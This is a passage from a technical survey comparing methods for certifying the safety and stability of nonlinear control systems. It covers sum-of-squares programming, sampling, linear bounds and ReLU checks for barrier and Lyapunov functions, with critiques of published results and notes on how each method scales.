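are all sums of squares, where the multipliers s₀, s₁ and s₂ are sums of squares too and ε is a small positive constant. Everything is linear in the unknown coefficients of h and the multipliers, so one semidefinite program finds them all. Replacing h′ ≥ 0 with h′ + αh ≥ 0 for a fixed α is less strict and still linear. Requiring this only where h ≥ 0 is less strict again, but it introduces a product of h and a multiplier, and the search then has to alternate between them.

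Even a two-state system can require a high degree. The Darboux system, a common benchmark, is

x₁′ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂²,

and its unsafe states are those with x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0. According to earlier work that Vertovec and colleagues cite, semidefinite programming finds no barrier function for it of degree less than six.

The simplest way to include a limited input is to choose a polynomial controller and prove that it respects the limits. For the one-state plant with h = 1 − x² and u = −2x, three identities are enough:

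h′ = 2x²·h, 2 − u = (1 + x)² + h, 2 + u = (1 − x)² + h.

The first shows that h never decreases inside the safe set, and the other two show that u stays between −2 and 2 there. Together they certify the interval from −1 to 1, including both endpoints.

A proof can also leave the controller open. If the inputs are unlimited, a state with ∇h · g ≠ 0 causes no difficulty, because a large enough input can always make h rise. Only states with h = 0, ∇h · g = 0 and ∇h · f < 0 are a problem. Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, expresses safety as the absence of solutions to a family of polynomial equations, and proves this equivalent to a pair of SOS constraints. The proof uses the Positivstellensatz, a theorem that guarantees an algebraic proof whenever polynomial equations and inequalities have no common solution. In the one-state example, ∇h · g = −2x,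 and

h − ½x(∇h · g) = 1.

If h and ∇h · g were both zero at some state, the equation would reduce to 0 = 1. Clark proposes an alternating search to find h, with special versions for bounded safe regions and convex unsafe regions.

A barrier function certified for unlimited inputs may require larger inputs than the actuators can deliver. In the one-state example, the interval from −r to r passes this test for every r, but with |u| ≤ 2 only intervals with r ≤ 1 are safe. Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, handle input limits that form a polyhedron, such as a box, without searching for a polynomial controller. Because the input enters linearly, the condition fails for every allowed input at a state only if it fails at every corner of the polyhedron. Proving that a suitable input always exists therefore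 means showing that a finite list of polynomial inequalities, one per corner, never all fail at the same state.

The one-state plant shows how such a proof can work. Let F₊ be the value of h′ when u = 2, and F₋ its value when u = −2. Then

(1 − x)²F₊ + (1 + x)²F₋ = 4x²(3 + x²)h.

The right-hand side is non-negative in the safe set. The two weights on the left are never negative and never both zero, so F₊ and F₋ cannot both be negative. This again certifies the full interval, without using a controller in the proof. A proof that lists every corner becomes long with many actuators.

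### Sampling in bands

In discrete time, the barrier condition is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. It contains no gradient, so h can be any Lipschitz continuous function. Mulagaleti and Del Prete train a controller together with h and pass the controller's output through a small optimisation problem whose solution always respects the input limits. This determines the input at each state before verification, so they check the condition on an ordinary closed loop.

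Their method saves samples because a state deep inside the safe set can lose much of its h in one step and still be safe. Suppose that every sample satisfies

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) + δ,

and that the goal is the weaker inequality h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − ᾱ)h(x) at every state, where ᾱ is larger than α. If L_h and L_f are Lipschitz constants of h and the closed loop, then among states with h ≥ γ, each state may be as far from its nearest sample as

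ε = (δ + (ᾱ − α)γ) / (L_h(L_f + 1 − ᾱ)).

This distance grows with γ. The program therefore divides the safe set into bands between level sets of h and sets the sampling density in each band based on the smallest value of h there.

The test system is a two-state oscillator that must stay outside a disc of radius 0.4 and inside one of radius 2.8. With α = 0.2, ᾱ = 0.4, δ = 0.01 and the paper's other constants, the formula allows a distance of 0.0034 next to the boundary and about 0.042 in the innermost band, so the innermost band needs about 150 times fewer samples per unit area than the region next to the boundary.

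| ᾱ | Samples without bands | Bands | Samples with bands | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 32 | 273,676 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 20 | 139,697 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 11 | 111,581 | 5.7 s |

A larger ᾱ allows h to fall faster, so the proof needs fewer samples. At ᾱ = 1, the proof would show only that the state stays in the safe set. The running time also depends on how many samples are discarded, because the program draws random states from a simpler set and keeps only those inside the band.

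Because the samples are random, the certificate holds with confidence at least (1 − θ)^q, where q is the number of bands and the user chooses θ. If all N samples in a band pass, then with confidence 1 − θ the failing states make up at most a fraction 7 ln(2/θ)/(3(N − 1)) of the band. When this fraction is small enough, the failing states cannot fill a large ball, so each should be close to a passing state. The Lipschitz bound then extends the weaker inequality to those failing states.

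The paper gives no θ for its example. With θ = 0.001 and 32 bands, the overall confidence would be 96.8%, so a random draw of samples would have at most a 3.2% chance of leading to a false certificate. The 96.8% is not the probability that a trajectory stays safe.

The argument has a gap when a band is thinner than the allowed distance. Only small balls fit inside such a band, even if every state in it fails, so the absence of a large ball of failing states does not rule out failures there. The confidence level also does not account for errors in L_f. The paper suggests, as one option, estimating this constant from pairs of sampled states, which can give too low a value. A regular grid with a passing sample for every cell that touches the safe set, together with a proven L_f, would fix both problems and make the confidence level unnecessary.

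### Linear bounds on a mesh of triangles

Vertovec and colleagues check barrier functions that are neural networks, in continuous time and with limited inputs. Their program divides the states into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each one it computes a linear lower bound on the whole barrier condition:

1. It bounds h above and below by linear bound propagation.
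2. It bounds the gradient of h. As α,β-CROWN does for a neural V, it puts linear bounds on the activation slopes. It then multiplies the layers' Jacobians together one at a time, starting from the output, and uses McCormick planes to keep each product linear.
3. It replaces f and g with first-order Taylor expansions and adds an interval that covers the error. Second derivatives give the size of the interval, or a Lipschitz constant if the plant has no simple formula.
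4. It multiplies the gradient by the dynamics, again with McCormick planes, and adds the best contribution from the inputs and the term αh.

A simplex passes if h is negative throughout it, because it then lies outside the set to be certified. A simplex of safe states also passes if the lower bound on the barrier condition is non-negative. The program also computes upper bounds on the condition, and if these show a violation, it has found a counterexample. If a simplex neither passes nor yields a counterexample, the program splits it along its longest edge. The paper uses simplices rather than boxes because the barrier condition ties several states together, which makes it hard to choose a good side of a box to cut, and because the longest edge of a simplex can run diagonally. Most of the splitting happens where h or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero.

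The printed formula for the inputs in step 4 is wrong because it uses the lower bound on cⱼ for both ends of the input range, which can overstate what the input contributes. For example, if cⱼ lies between −1 and 1 and |uⱼ| ≤ 1, the formula gives a guaranteed contribution of 1, but the input contributes nothing when cⱼ is 0. When aⱼ is negative, the aⱼ term must use the upper bound on cⱼ. Only two of the six benchmarks have free inputs, and their results need to be checked again if the program follows the printed formula.

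Every barrier function in the experiments uses tanh. The program verified one barrier function for each benchmark on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Where the experiments compared it with dReal, both tools checked the same networks.

| Neurons in each layer of h | Time | Simplices examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timed out |
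| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The new program is more than 300 times faster on the two problems that dReal solved. Network size does not explain all the differences in run time. dReal timed out on one network as small as the two it had handled, and the new program's slowest run was also on a network of that size. In that run, the program examined three million simplices, over 300 times as many as in the run with the largest network.

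### Barrier functions with kinks

A barrier function made from ReLU neurons has no gradient where two of its linear pieces meet. These states form a vanishingly small part of the state space, but they can still make a safe-looking set unsafe. Zhang and colleagues give this example, in which the input has no limits:

x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The set h ≥ 0 is a diamond. Wherever h has a gradient, ∇h · g is 1 or −1, so some input always satisfies the ordinary condition. But at the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input, and the state leaves the diamond. Just to the right of the corner the input must be about −5 or less, and just to the left it must be about 5 or more. Both push the state back towards the line x₁ = 0, where neither works.

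The condition Zhang and colleagues prove requires a single input at each boundary state. Where several linear pieces meet, this input must move the state into one of them, or along its edge, without lowering that piece's formula for h. At (0, 1), moving into the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0, but keeping h from falling there requires −u − 5 ≥ 0. No u satisfies both, and the left-hand piece fails in the same way.

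Their verifier lists the linear pieces that the boundary passes through and the places where they meet. Within a piece, the requirements on u at a given state, including the input limits, are linear inequalities. By Farkas's lemma, these inequalities have no solution exactly when some sum of non-negative multiples of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The verifier therefore searches for a state and multiples that produce a contradiction. If none exist, every state in the piece has a suitable input. A similar search covers the places where pieces meet.

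For the Darboux system, the verifier checked a ReLU barrier function with 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds, while dReal could not finish checking one with 64 neurons in three hours. For a six-state model of one spacecraft approaching another, the barrier function had three layers of 32 neurons. The verifier had to examine 207,405 linear pieces and took 3.9 hours.

Some other verifiers assign ReLU a slope even at its kink, by treating the slope as a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that the theorem behind such checks requires h to have a continuous gradient. The objection matters even in one dimension. Take

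h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is just another way of writing h = x. If the slope of ReLU at zero is 0, the computed slope of h at x = 0 is also 0. A test on the boundary would then accept any plant, including x′ = −1, which carries the state straight out of the set x ≥ 0.

Allowing any slope between 0 and 1 at the kink avoids this error when the controller is fixed, because a pass then covers the true slopes on both sides. With a free input, the verifier must also find one input that works for all the slopes. A verifier that chooses the best input separately for each slope would still accept the diamond.

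Ren and colleagues replace the step function with an exact condition for systems whose controller is fixed. Let h = wᵢ · x + bᵢ on linear piece i, and let f be the velocity of the closed loop. If h is positive inside the safe set and zero only on its boundary, no trajectory leaves the set exactly when

wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x in piece i,

for every piece that the boundary cuts through or runs along a face of. Pieces that only touch the boundary at a corner do not count. In the one-dimensional example, both pieces count and both have slope 1, so the condition correctly rejects x′ = −1.

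This condition also requires fewer checks. If ten linear pieces meet at a boundary state, Zhang and colleagues' method may have to examine 1,023 combinations of them, but the new condition requires examining at most ten pieces. The program finds a first piece by bisecting a line between a safe state and an unsafe one, then moves from one boundary piece to the next across shared faces. If the boundary is disconnected, the program will miss part of it. In each piece, an optimiser looks for a state where wᵢ · f is negative. If it finds one, h is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, dReal tries to prove that no such state exists.

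Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems with two to six states, and their program either verified or refuted every one. Zhang and colleagues' program verified five, all on the two-state system. Those five results are valid only if its optimiser found the true minimum of a nonlinear problem, which ordinary solvers do not guarantee. Ren and colleagues' program was faster in nearly every case, but it took 8.6 hours on a six-state system with a network of only 24 neurons.

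### What each method requires

| Method | Plant | Barrier function | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS programming | polynomial, or polynomial after a change of variables | polynomial | limits that form a polyhedron, or a polynomial controller |
| Sampling (Mulagaleti and Del Prete) | discrete time, with a known bound on its Lipschitz constant | any function with a known Lipschitz constant | a fixed controller that respects the limits |
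| Linear bounds (Vertovec and colleagues) | input enters linearly, and f and g have computable linear bounds | neural network, smooth in all the experiments | a range for each input |
| Exact ReLU check (Zhang and colleagues) | input enters linearly | ReLU network | limits that form a polyhedron |
| Exact ReLU check (Ren and colleagues) | closed loop with a locally Lipschitz velocity | ReLU network whose boundary is in one part | a fixed controller |

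Methods that require a fixed controller cannot simply use the best corner of the input box at each state. The resulting controller jumps from one limit to the other wherever cⱼ changes sign, so the closed loop has no Lipschitz constant there. For the one-state plant, it applies −2 for every positive x and 2 for every negative x. The controller u = −2x keeps the state in the same interval without jumping, but someone has to find such a controller before the check can begin.

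## How much of the true region each method certifies

Given unlimited computing time, SOS programming, Lipschitz grids and branch-and-bound prove the same inequalities. Suppose F(x) > 0 at every state of a closed and bounded set, so that F has a positive minimum m there. Each method then eventually finds a proof, under its own conditions:

- SOS programming succeeds at some finite degree, provided that F is a polynomial and the set meets the conditions of Putinar's theorem.
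- A Lipschitz grid succeeds once every state is closer than m/L to its sample, where L is a proven upper bound.
- Branch-and-bound succeeds once the error of its bound is below m on every remaining box. The bound must approach the true minimum as a box shrinks, and the splitting rule must eventually shorten every side of a box that keeps failing.

The derivative of V along trajectories, V′, is zero at the equilibrium and often also at the edge of the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts on the edge stays on it, so if the edge is a level set of V, then V is constant along that trajectory and V′ = 0. This is why none of the three methods certifies the whole region at once. They certify sublevel sets that approach the edge, and they differ in how quickly the computation grows as the sets get closer to it.

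The one-state example x′ = −x + x³ shows the difference. With V = x², these are the numbers of equal cells needed to cover the states from 0.1 to a given outer limit:

| Outer limit | Lipschitz constant assembled from the parts | Exact Lipschitz constant | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 206 | 37 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 273 | 77 | 1 |
| 0.999 | about 990 | 82 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | about 9,900 | 82 | 1 |

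With the assembled constant, each further step towards the edge eventually requires ten times as many cells. Near the edge, that constant is about 12.8 while the true slope is about 4, so the margin includes an error that the shrinking F is too small to offset. The earlier SOS identity covers every limit below 1 with the same multiplier.

Barreau and Bastianello (2024), in *Learning and Verifying Maximal Taylor-Neural Lyapunov functions*, derive a similar rule for any number of states. They scale V so that V = 1 at the edge, and they train it to satisfy V′ ≤ −β²(1 − V)‖x‖² for some constant β. On the set V ≤ c, outside a small cube of half-width Δ₀ around the origin, V then falls at a rate of at least β²(1 − c)Δ₀². Grid cells of half-width

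β²(1 − c)Δ₀² / (L√n)

are therefore small enough, where n is the number of states. (The paper prints β instead of β².) Halving the uncertified margin 1 − c halves the allowed width, which takes four times as many cells with two states and 64 times as many with six.

### Polynomial and neural Lyapunov functions

Polynomials and neural networks can both approximate a smooth Lyapunov function V and its gradient arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. If the linearised closed loop is stable, either family can therefore in principle certify nearly all of the true region, given a high enough degree or a large enough network. Barreau and Bastianello prove a result of this kind for their networks. In practice, the comparison is between polynomials of a degree that solvers can handle and networks small enough to verify.

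Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, make that comparison on two plants. They train a network to solve Zubov's equation and then use dReal to find the largest sublevel set that passes. Each network has two layers of 30 tanh neurons. The competitor is a degree-six polynomial V from the alternating SOS search that Packard and colleagues describe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, repeat the experiment with a published software tool. The percentages are shares of the true region of attraction:

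| System | SOS, degree six | Neural, 2023 | Neural, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 94.17% | 95.64% | 94.78% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 70.88% | 85.12% | 85.21% |
| Two-machine power system | 18.53% | 82.52% | 82.34% |

The SOS figures in the 2024 paper differ from those of 2023 by at most 0.07 percentage points.

At μ = 1 the two families certify nearly the same share of the true region. The neural result dropped by 0.86 points between the two papers, more than its 0.68-point lead in the second.

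At μ = 3 the boundary of the region bends more sharply, and the network does much better than the degree-six polynomial. But the network has 1,051 weights and biases, while a degree-six polynomial in two variables has 25 free coefficients without its constant and linear terms. A degree-12 polynomial would have 88, and the largest Gram matrix for its decrease condition could have as few as 36 rows, which is small for a semidefinite program. Rounding errors might spoil the solution at that degree, but the comparison doesn't include a polynomial above degree six for this oscillator, so it shows only that degree-six polynomials are too inflexible for this boundary.

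The largest gap, on the power system, is also the least convincing as evidence against SOS. The system is

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −0.5x₂ − sin(x₁ + π/3) + sin(π/3),

where x₁ is an angle measured from its equilibrium value. For the SOS search, Liu and colleagues replaced the sine with a Taylor polynomial. An exact alternative is to add s = sin x₁ and c = cos x₁ as variables, as with the pendulum earlier. In those variables the system even has a simple energy function,

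V = ½x₂² − ½c + (√3/2)s − (√3/2)x₁ + ½,

with V′ = −½x₂². On its own this V certifies only a small region, which reaches from about −0.54 to 1.05 in x₁ and to 0.43 in x₂. A search over polynomials of higher degree in the same variables could start from it, and would involve no Taylor error.

Liu and colleagues report that a higher degree did not seem to improve the SOS result on this system, which suggests that something else limited it. The limit may have come from the simple shape, such as a disc, that the alternating search uses to measure size. The power system has an unstable equilibrium at (π/3, 0), so no disc around the origin with a radius above 1.05 can fit inside the true region. If the search used a disc, then once the disc was close to that limit, expanding the certified region in other directions would barely have increased the measured size. The multipliers may also have limited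 the result, since the main text gives the degree of V but not theirs.

Other results in the same papers suggest that the goal of the search matters more than whether V is a network. When the LyZNet team ran Fossil 2.0, another tool that can train neural Lyapunov functions, on the Van der Pol oscillator, it certified a smaller region than a quadratic V did. On a ten-state system with weak quadratic coupling, the team's own network also certified a smaller region than a quadratic V, because they had to keep the network small enough for dReal to check. The advantage on the harder plants came from Zubov's equation, which provides information about the region's boundary during training. Liu and colleagues point out that Jones and Peet's SOS program uses an inequality of the same form, but their experiments use the older alternating method as the baseline. Comparing the two Zubov-based methods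 directly would be more informative about the two families.

The networks also fell short of an exact solution of Zubov's equation, for which every level below 1 would be valid. The largest levels that passed in 2023 were 0.898, 0.640 and 0.742, in the order of the table. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to approximation error and to the trade-off between making a network flexible enough to fit the boundary and keeping it simple enough to verify.

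### A quadratic term with a neural correction

Barreau and Bastianello build V from a quadratic term ½xᵀPx, where P comes from the linearised plant, and cubic terms whose coefficients are the outputs of a neural network. The cubic terms are negligible close to the origin, so V decreases there whatever the network's weights, and the network only has to shape V farther out. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they train the network without simulated trajectories.

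On the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1, the resulting region reportedly covers 90.44% of the true region, compared with 94.17% for SOS and 95.64% for LyZNet. Training diverged for larger μ.

These three percentages are not equally reliable. dReal proved the LyZNet region, but nothing indicates that Barreau and Bastianello proved theirs. Their grid check needs a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of V, and they say that deriving one is beyond the scope of their paper. The 90.44% is a share of 3,911 sampled states, so it measures the size of the candidate's region but does not prove that V decreases throughout it.

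The paper says it tested all three methods on the same 3,911 states. That cannot be right for LyZNet's figure of 95.64%, because the nearest percentages possible with 3,911 states round to 95.63% and 95.65%. The LyZNet and SOS figures both match those in Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper to the last digit, so they probably come from there.

A four-point difference from a single training run is also weak evidence. Barreau and Bastianello trained ten times from different starting weights. Only 58.1% of the states in at least one of the resulting regions were in all ten, partly because one run produced a much smaller region than the rest.

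### What a box leaves out

Even with a perfect bound and a good V, a verifier can only certify states that it checks. Earlier methods proved that V decreases throughout a box, then kept the largest sublevel set of V inside it. In the example from Yang and colleagues, where x⁺ = 0.9x and V = ‖x‖², this two-step test certifies only a disc of area π, while their own condition certifies the entire box, a square of area 4.

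The gain of 27% grows quickly with the number of states, because the largest ball inside a cube fills only 31% of it in four dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. If the same closed loop had twelve states, the two-step test would discard almost all of the region it had checked.

The loss also depends on V. If V is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, it also falls at every step, and its sublevel sets are squares, so the two-step test would certify the full square. The more careful test is therefore unnecessary when the level sets of V match the region being checked, but for most plants nobody knows such a V beforehand.

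*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) also attributes regions that are often much smaller than necessary to the two-step approach, and it changes the training instead of the final test. Its V is a quadratic term plus the square of a small network's output. A grid point counts as certified if V falls there and at every other grid point with an equal or lower value of V. Training maximises a smooth version of the number of certified points, which directly rewards a larger sublevel set. dReal then checks the result.

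Their theorem about this set omits a condition on the box. Take

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, V = x₁² + 5x₂²,

for which V′ = −2(x₁ − 2x₂)² − 2x₂². V falls at every nonzero state of the square from −1 to 1, so the theorem as stated would make the entire square invariant. But at (0.99, 0.9), x₁ grows at a rate of 2.61 and the state leaves the square. The theorem holds if the sublevel set stays clear of the edge.

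Choosing a larger box can matter far more than any of these refinements. In Yang and colleagues' example, the same argument works for a square ten times as wide, which has 100 times the area.

### Regions up to 150,000 times larger

Li and colleagues enlarge the box during training and report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of previous methods. The volumes below are averages over successful training runs, and the baseline is the best of the three earlier methods they tested. The last column gives the root of the volume ratio, which shows how much wider the region is in a typical direction.

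| System | Best baseline | Li and colleagues | Ratio | Ratio per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (2 states) | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor (2 states) | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Cart-pole (4 states) | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 |
| PVTOL aircraft (6 states) | 50 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 |
| Planar quadrotor (6 states) | 45 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | 7.3 |

PVTOL stands for planar vertical take-off and landing. The lower end of the claimed range is too high, since the gain is 2.3 for the double integrator, 2.9 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 3.8 for the pendulum with a weak motor. At the upper end, a factor of 149,000 in volume means the region is about seven times as wide in each of six directions. That is still a large improvement, but the same widening in two dimensions would give a much smaller factor.

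The evidence also differs between rows. Li and colleagues formally verified the systems with two and four states, except for a small set around the equilibrium covering less than 0.1% of the region. For the six-state systems, they ran a gradient-based search for states where V fails to fall and found none, which is a serious test but can miss a violation. The only formal result for the quadrotor is that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, which does not show that trajectories in it converge.

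They also trained a controller for a twelve-state quadrotor, for which none of the earlier methods produced a region. More than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region all converged. But a longer search often found states in the region where V rises, so in those cases V is not a Lyapunov function there. The controller may well stabilise the quadrotor from every state in the region, but a proof would need a different V or a smaller region.

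The largest formally verified gain is a factor of 330, for the cart-pole. Only one of the five baseline runs succeeded, so the baseline average reflects a single run and is weak evidence of what that method could do with more attempts.

These ratios reflect changes in the controller, V, the box and the way of choosing training data, rather than a change of verifier. Yang and colleagues, who supplied one of the baselines, use α,β-CROWN too. The baselines also work in discrete time, while Li and colleagues work in continuous time. A new controller can enlarge the true region of attraction as well as the certified one, and that part of the gain comes from better control rather than less conservative certification. To separate the two effects, one would have to report how much of the true region each method certifies for its own controller.

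### The same certificate with a different verifier

Once the closed loop and V are fixed, there is a largest level up to which V falls, and no sound verifier can go beyond it. Packard and colleagues' first V for the Van der Pol oscillator, V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂², gives a simple test. Its derivative is

V′ = −x₁² − x₂² − x₁³x₂ + 2x₁²x₂².

Apart from the origin, the lowest value of V at which V′ reaches zero is about 2.3045, near the state (0.86, −0.75). The SOS proof with a quadratic multiplier certified the region up to V = 2.3, so it lost at most a fraction of a percent to the looseness of the method. With the same V, a Lipschitz grid or a branch-and-bound verifier could gain at most that fraction. The SOS proof missed the rest of the true region because of the shape of V.

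If two verifiers are complete and check the same V, a looser bound does not make the final region smaller as long as there is time to keep splitting. Studies that give two verifiers the same V therefore usually compare running times. Li and colleagues do so for dReal and α,β-CROWN, as do Wei and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues for their own programs. A looser bound does make the region smaller when time runs out, or when the method uses one bound for the whole set and never splits it.

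The LyZNet paper contains a case of the latter. The plant is the ten-state system on which a quadratic V beat the network. Its first equation is

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1x₉²,

and the others have the same form or lack the quadratic term. Liu and colleagues treat each state as a separate subsystem with its own function ½xᵢ² and look for the largest cube that no trajectory leaves. They keep the plant and these functions fixed and try two checks, both with dReal. One bounds the Jacobian of the nonlinear terms, and the other tests the decrease condition directly.

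The result can be worked out by hand. Suppose every state lies between −r and r, and x₁ = r. At worst,

x₁′ = −r + 0.5r + 0.1r²,

which is negative for r < 5. The Jacobian check uses the slope of 0.1x₉², which can be as large as 0.2r, and assumes this slope all the way from the origin. It therefore allows for a term of 0.2r² where the true one is at most 0.1r², and it succeeds only for r < 2.5. The reported levels, 3.12 and 12.50, correspond to exactly these two half-widths. In ten dimensions, a cube twice as wide has about a thousand times the volume. The direct check took 23 seconds and the Jacobian check 4.6.

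Grouping the states differently recovers much of the loss without changing the bound. If each subsystem contains two states, the terms 0.5x₂ and −0.5x₁ cancel in the derivative of ½(x₁² + x₂²), so the proof no longer has to allow for them. The Jacobian check then certifies a disc of radius 5 for each of the five pairs.

The same Jacobian bound can also lose nothing at all. For a pendulum with a linear controller,

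x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −sin x₁ − x₂ − 2.4142x₁ − 2.3163x₂,

the only nonlinear part is x₁ − sin x₁, whose slope lies between 0 and 2. With the quadratic V from the linearised system, the proof works as long as a certain multiple of this slope stays below 0.9999. Its largest value is 0.975, so the closed loop converges from every state in the plane, and dReal confirms this within a millisecond. How much a loose bound costs therefore depends on how much slack the closed loop has.

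When dReal checks the decrease condition directly, it tends to report false counterexamples close to the equilibrium at the origin, where V′ is almost zero. The LyZNet tool therefore uses the Jacobian bound for a small set around the equilibrium, then checks the decrease condition directly to show that trajectories from a larger set reach the small one. Together, the two checks prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, which neither a Lipschitz grid nor ordinary box splitting can do alone.

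Comparisons for neural-network controllers rarely isolate the effect of the verifier. For example, Newton and Papachristodoulou certified a larger region than a method based on Zames–Falb multipliers did for the same controller, but the two methods also used different forms of the Lyapunov function V.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of verifiers needs a closed loop and a V that all three approaches can handle, which in practice means polynomials. The Van der Pol oscillator with the quadratic V above could serve as a first test, because the best possible level is known to be 2.3045. Each program would run on the same computer with the same time limit and report the largest level it proved. Repeating the test with limits of a second, a minute and an hour would show how quickly each one approaches the best level. All the programs would also have to treat the equilibrium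 in the same way, either by proving convergence to it or by excluding a neighbourhood of the same size.

A test of certificate families would keep the closed loop fixed but let each method search for its own V. The SOS method should try several degrees for V and its multipliers, use exact descriptions of sines and input limits, and maximise a measure closer to area than the radius of a disc. In Richards and colleagues' pendulum comparison, the SOS candidate came from a model without the torque limit, which shows how much a careless baseline can matter. The neural method should report every training run, including failures. Both should report the share of the true region they certify, counting only states covered by a proof.

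Methods that also design the controller can be compared fairly only if they use the same plant, the same input limits and the same choice of continuous or discrete time. They also need the same limits on the region of operation, because a method that can expand its box without restriction will certify a larger region than one that has to stay inside a fixed box, whichever verifier they use.

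## How far each method scales

The amount of computation a proof needs depends on the number of states, the degree of the polynomials, the number of neurons and how close the inequality comes to equality. SOS programs remain manageable with many states if the degree is low, but they grow quickly with the number of neurons. In branch-and-bound, an extra neuron adds little computation, but each extra state can multiply the number of boxes.

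### The size of the Gram matrix

Writing a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables as a sum of squares can require every monomial of degree up to d. There are (n + d choose d) of them, and the Gram matrix has one row for each.

| Variables | Rows, degree 4 | Rows, degree 6 | Rows, degree 8 | Coefficients to match, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 70 | 210 |
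| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 | 924 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 | 18,564 |
| 29 | 465 | 4,960 | 40,920 | 1,623,160 |

At a fixed degree, the number of rows grows like a power of n, much more slowly than exponentially. The quantity in the last column is often the main obstacle, because a standard interior-point solver stores a square matrix with one row per coefficient. At degree six, that matrix takes about 2.8 gigabytes for 12 variables and 21 terabytes for 29.

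The size of an SOS program depends on the degree of the decrease condition, which is usually higher than the degree of V. If V has degree six and the closed loop has degree three, V′ has degree eight, and a multiplier can raise the degree further. In *Sampling Quotient-Ring Sum-of-Squares Programs for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Systems*, Shen and Tedrake (2020) estimate that earlier SOS methods scale to 10 to 15 states.

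### Sparsity, DSOS and SDSOS

Some sum-of-squares programs can be made smaller without making the test more conservative. If a polynomial stays the same when all the states change sign together, its Gram matrix splits into one block for monomials of even degree and another for those of odd degree. For a degree-six polynomial in six states, this replaces a matrix with 84 rows with blocks of 22 and 62 rows.

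Other reductions can miss proofs that the full program would find. Suppose 12 states form a chain in which each affects only its neighbours. Searching for a separate sum of squares in each group of three consecutive states replaces a matrix of 455 rows with ten matrices of 20 rows. But this rules out squares that mix distant states, even if their unwanted terms would have cancelled. V must also have the chain structure, which the best V often lacks. Even for a sparse linear system, the matrix P that solves the Lyapunov equation is usually full.

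Shen's thesis takes this idea further by splitting the plant into subsystems. Each subsystem gets its own function, under conditions strict enough to guarantee that their sum falls. On a 16-state Lotka–Volterra model, which describes interacting populations, the search took 0.22 seconds in total. An earlier method found its three functions in about a second but needed at least 689 more to find weights for combining them, because that step involved all 16 states. Shen reused the earlier paper's division into subsystems and its reported times, so the two methods may have run on different computers.

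DSOS and SDSOS programs keep the Gram matrix at full size but replace the semidefinite condition with one that takes less computation. A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. DSOS requires this directly, which turns the search into a linear program. SDSOS requires it only after the solver rescales the rows and columns, which leads to a second-order cone program. That is harder to solve than a linear program but easier than a semidefinite one.

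Krstić's system shows the difference between DSOS and SDSOS. In the Gram matrix for −V′ given earlier, the row for y has 2 on the diagonal and 1, 0 and −2 elsewhere. DSOS fails because 2 is less than 3, the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. No other Gram matrix helps, because the polynomial fixes the 1 and the −2. Doubling the row and column for y changes the row's entries to 8, 2, 0 and −4. Every row then passes, so SDSOS succeeds.

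SDSOS can also miss simple sums of squares. The Gram matrix of (x + y + z)² has a 1 in every position, and no rescaling makes it diagonally dominant. In the coordinate w = x + y + z, the same polynomial is w², which passes, so the outcome depends on the choice of coordinates. A failed DSOS or SDSOS program is therefore weaker evidence against V than a failed SOS program of the same degree.

### Sampling the states where V′ = 0

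Shen and Tedrake avoid this loss by removing the multipliers. They fix the closed loop and V in advance and search only for the level ρ and a Gram matrix. They require V ≥ ρ wherever V′ = 0, except at the origin, which is the condition introduced earlier for a fixed V. The Hessian of V′ at the origin must also be negative definite, which ensures that V falls nearby.

In the one-state example, V′ = −2x² + 2x⁴ is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. The program requires x²(V − ρ) to equal a sum of squares at those three points. At −1 and 1 this means 1 − ρ ≥ 0, so the largest level ρ is 1, which is correct.

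With more states, V′ = 0 describes a curve or surface with infinitely many points, but a finite sample can still be enough. If two polynomials of limited degree agree at enough points in general position on the surface, they agree on all of it, just as three points determine a parabola. Shen and Tedrake say their result is correct with probability one if the random samples pass a rank test.

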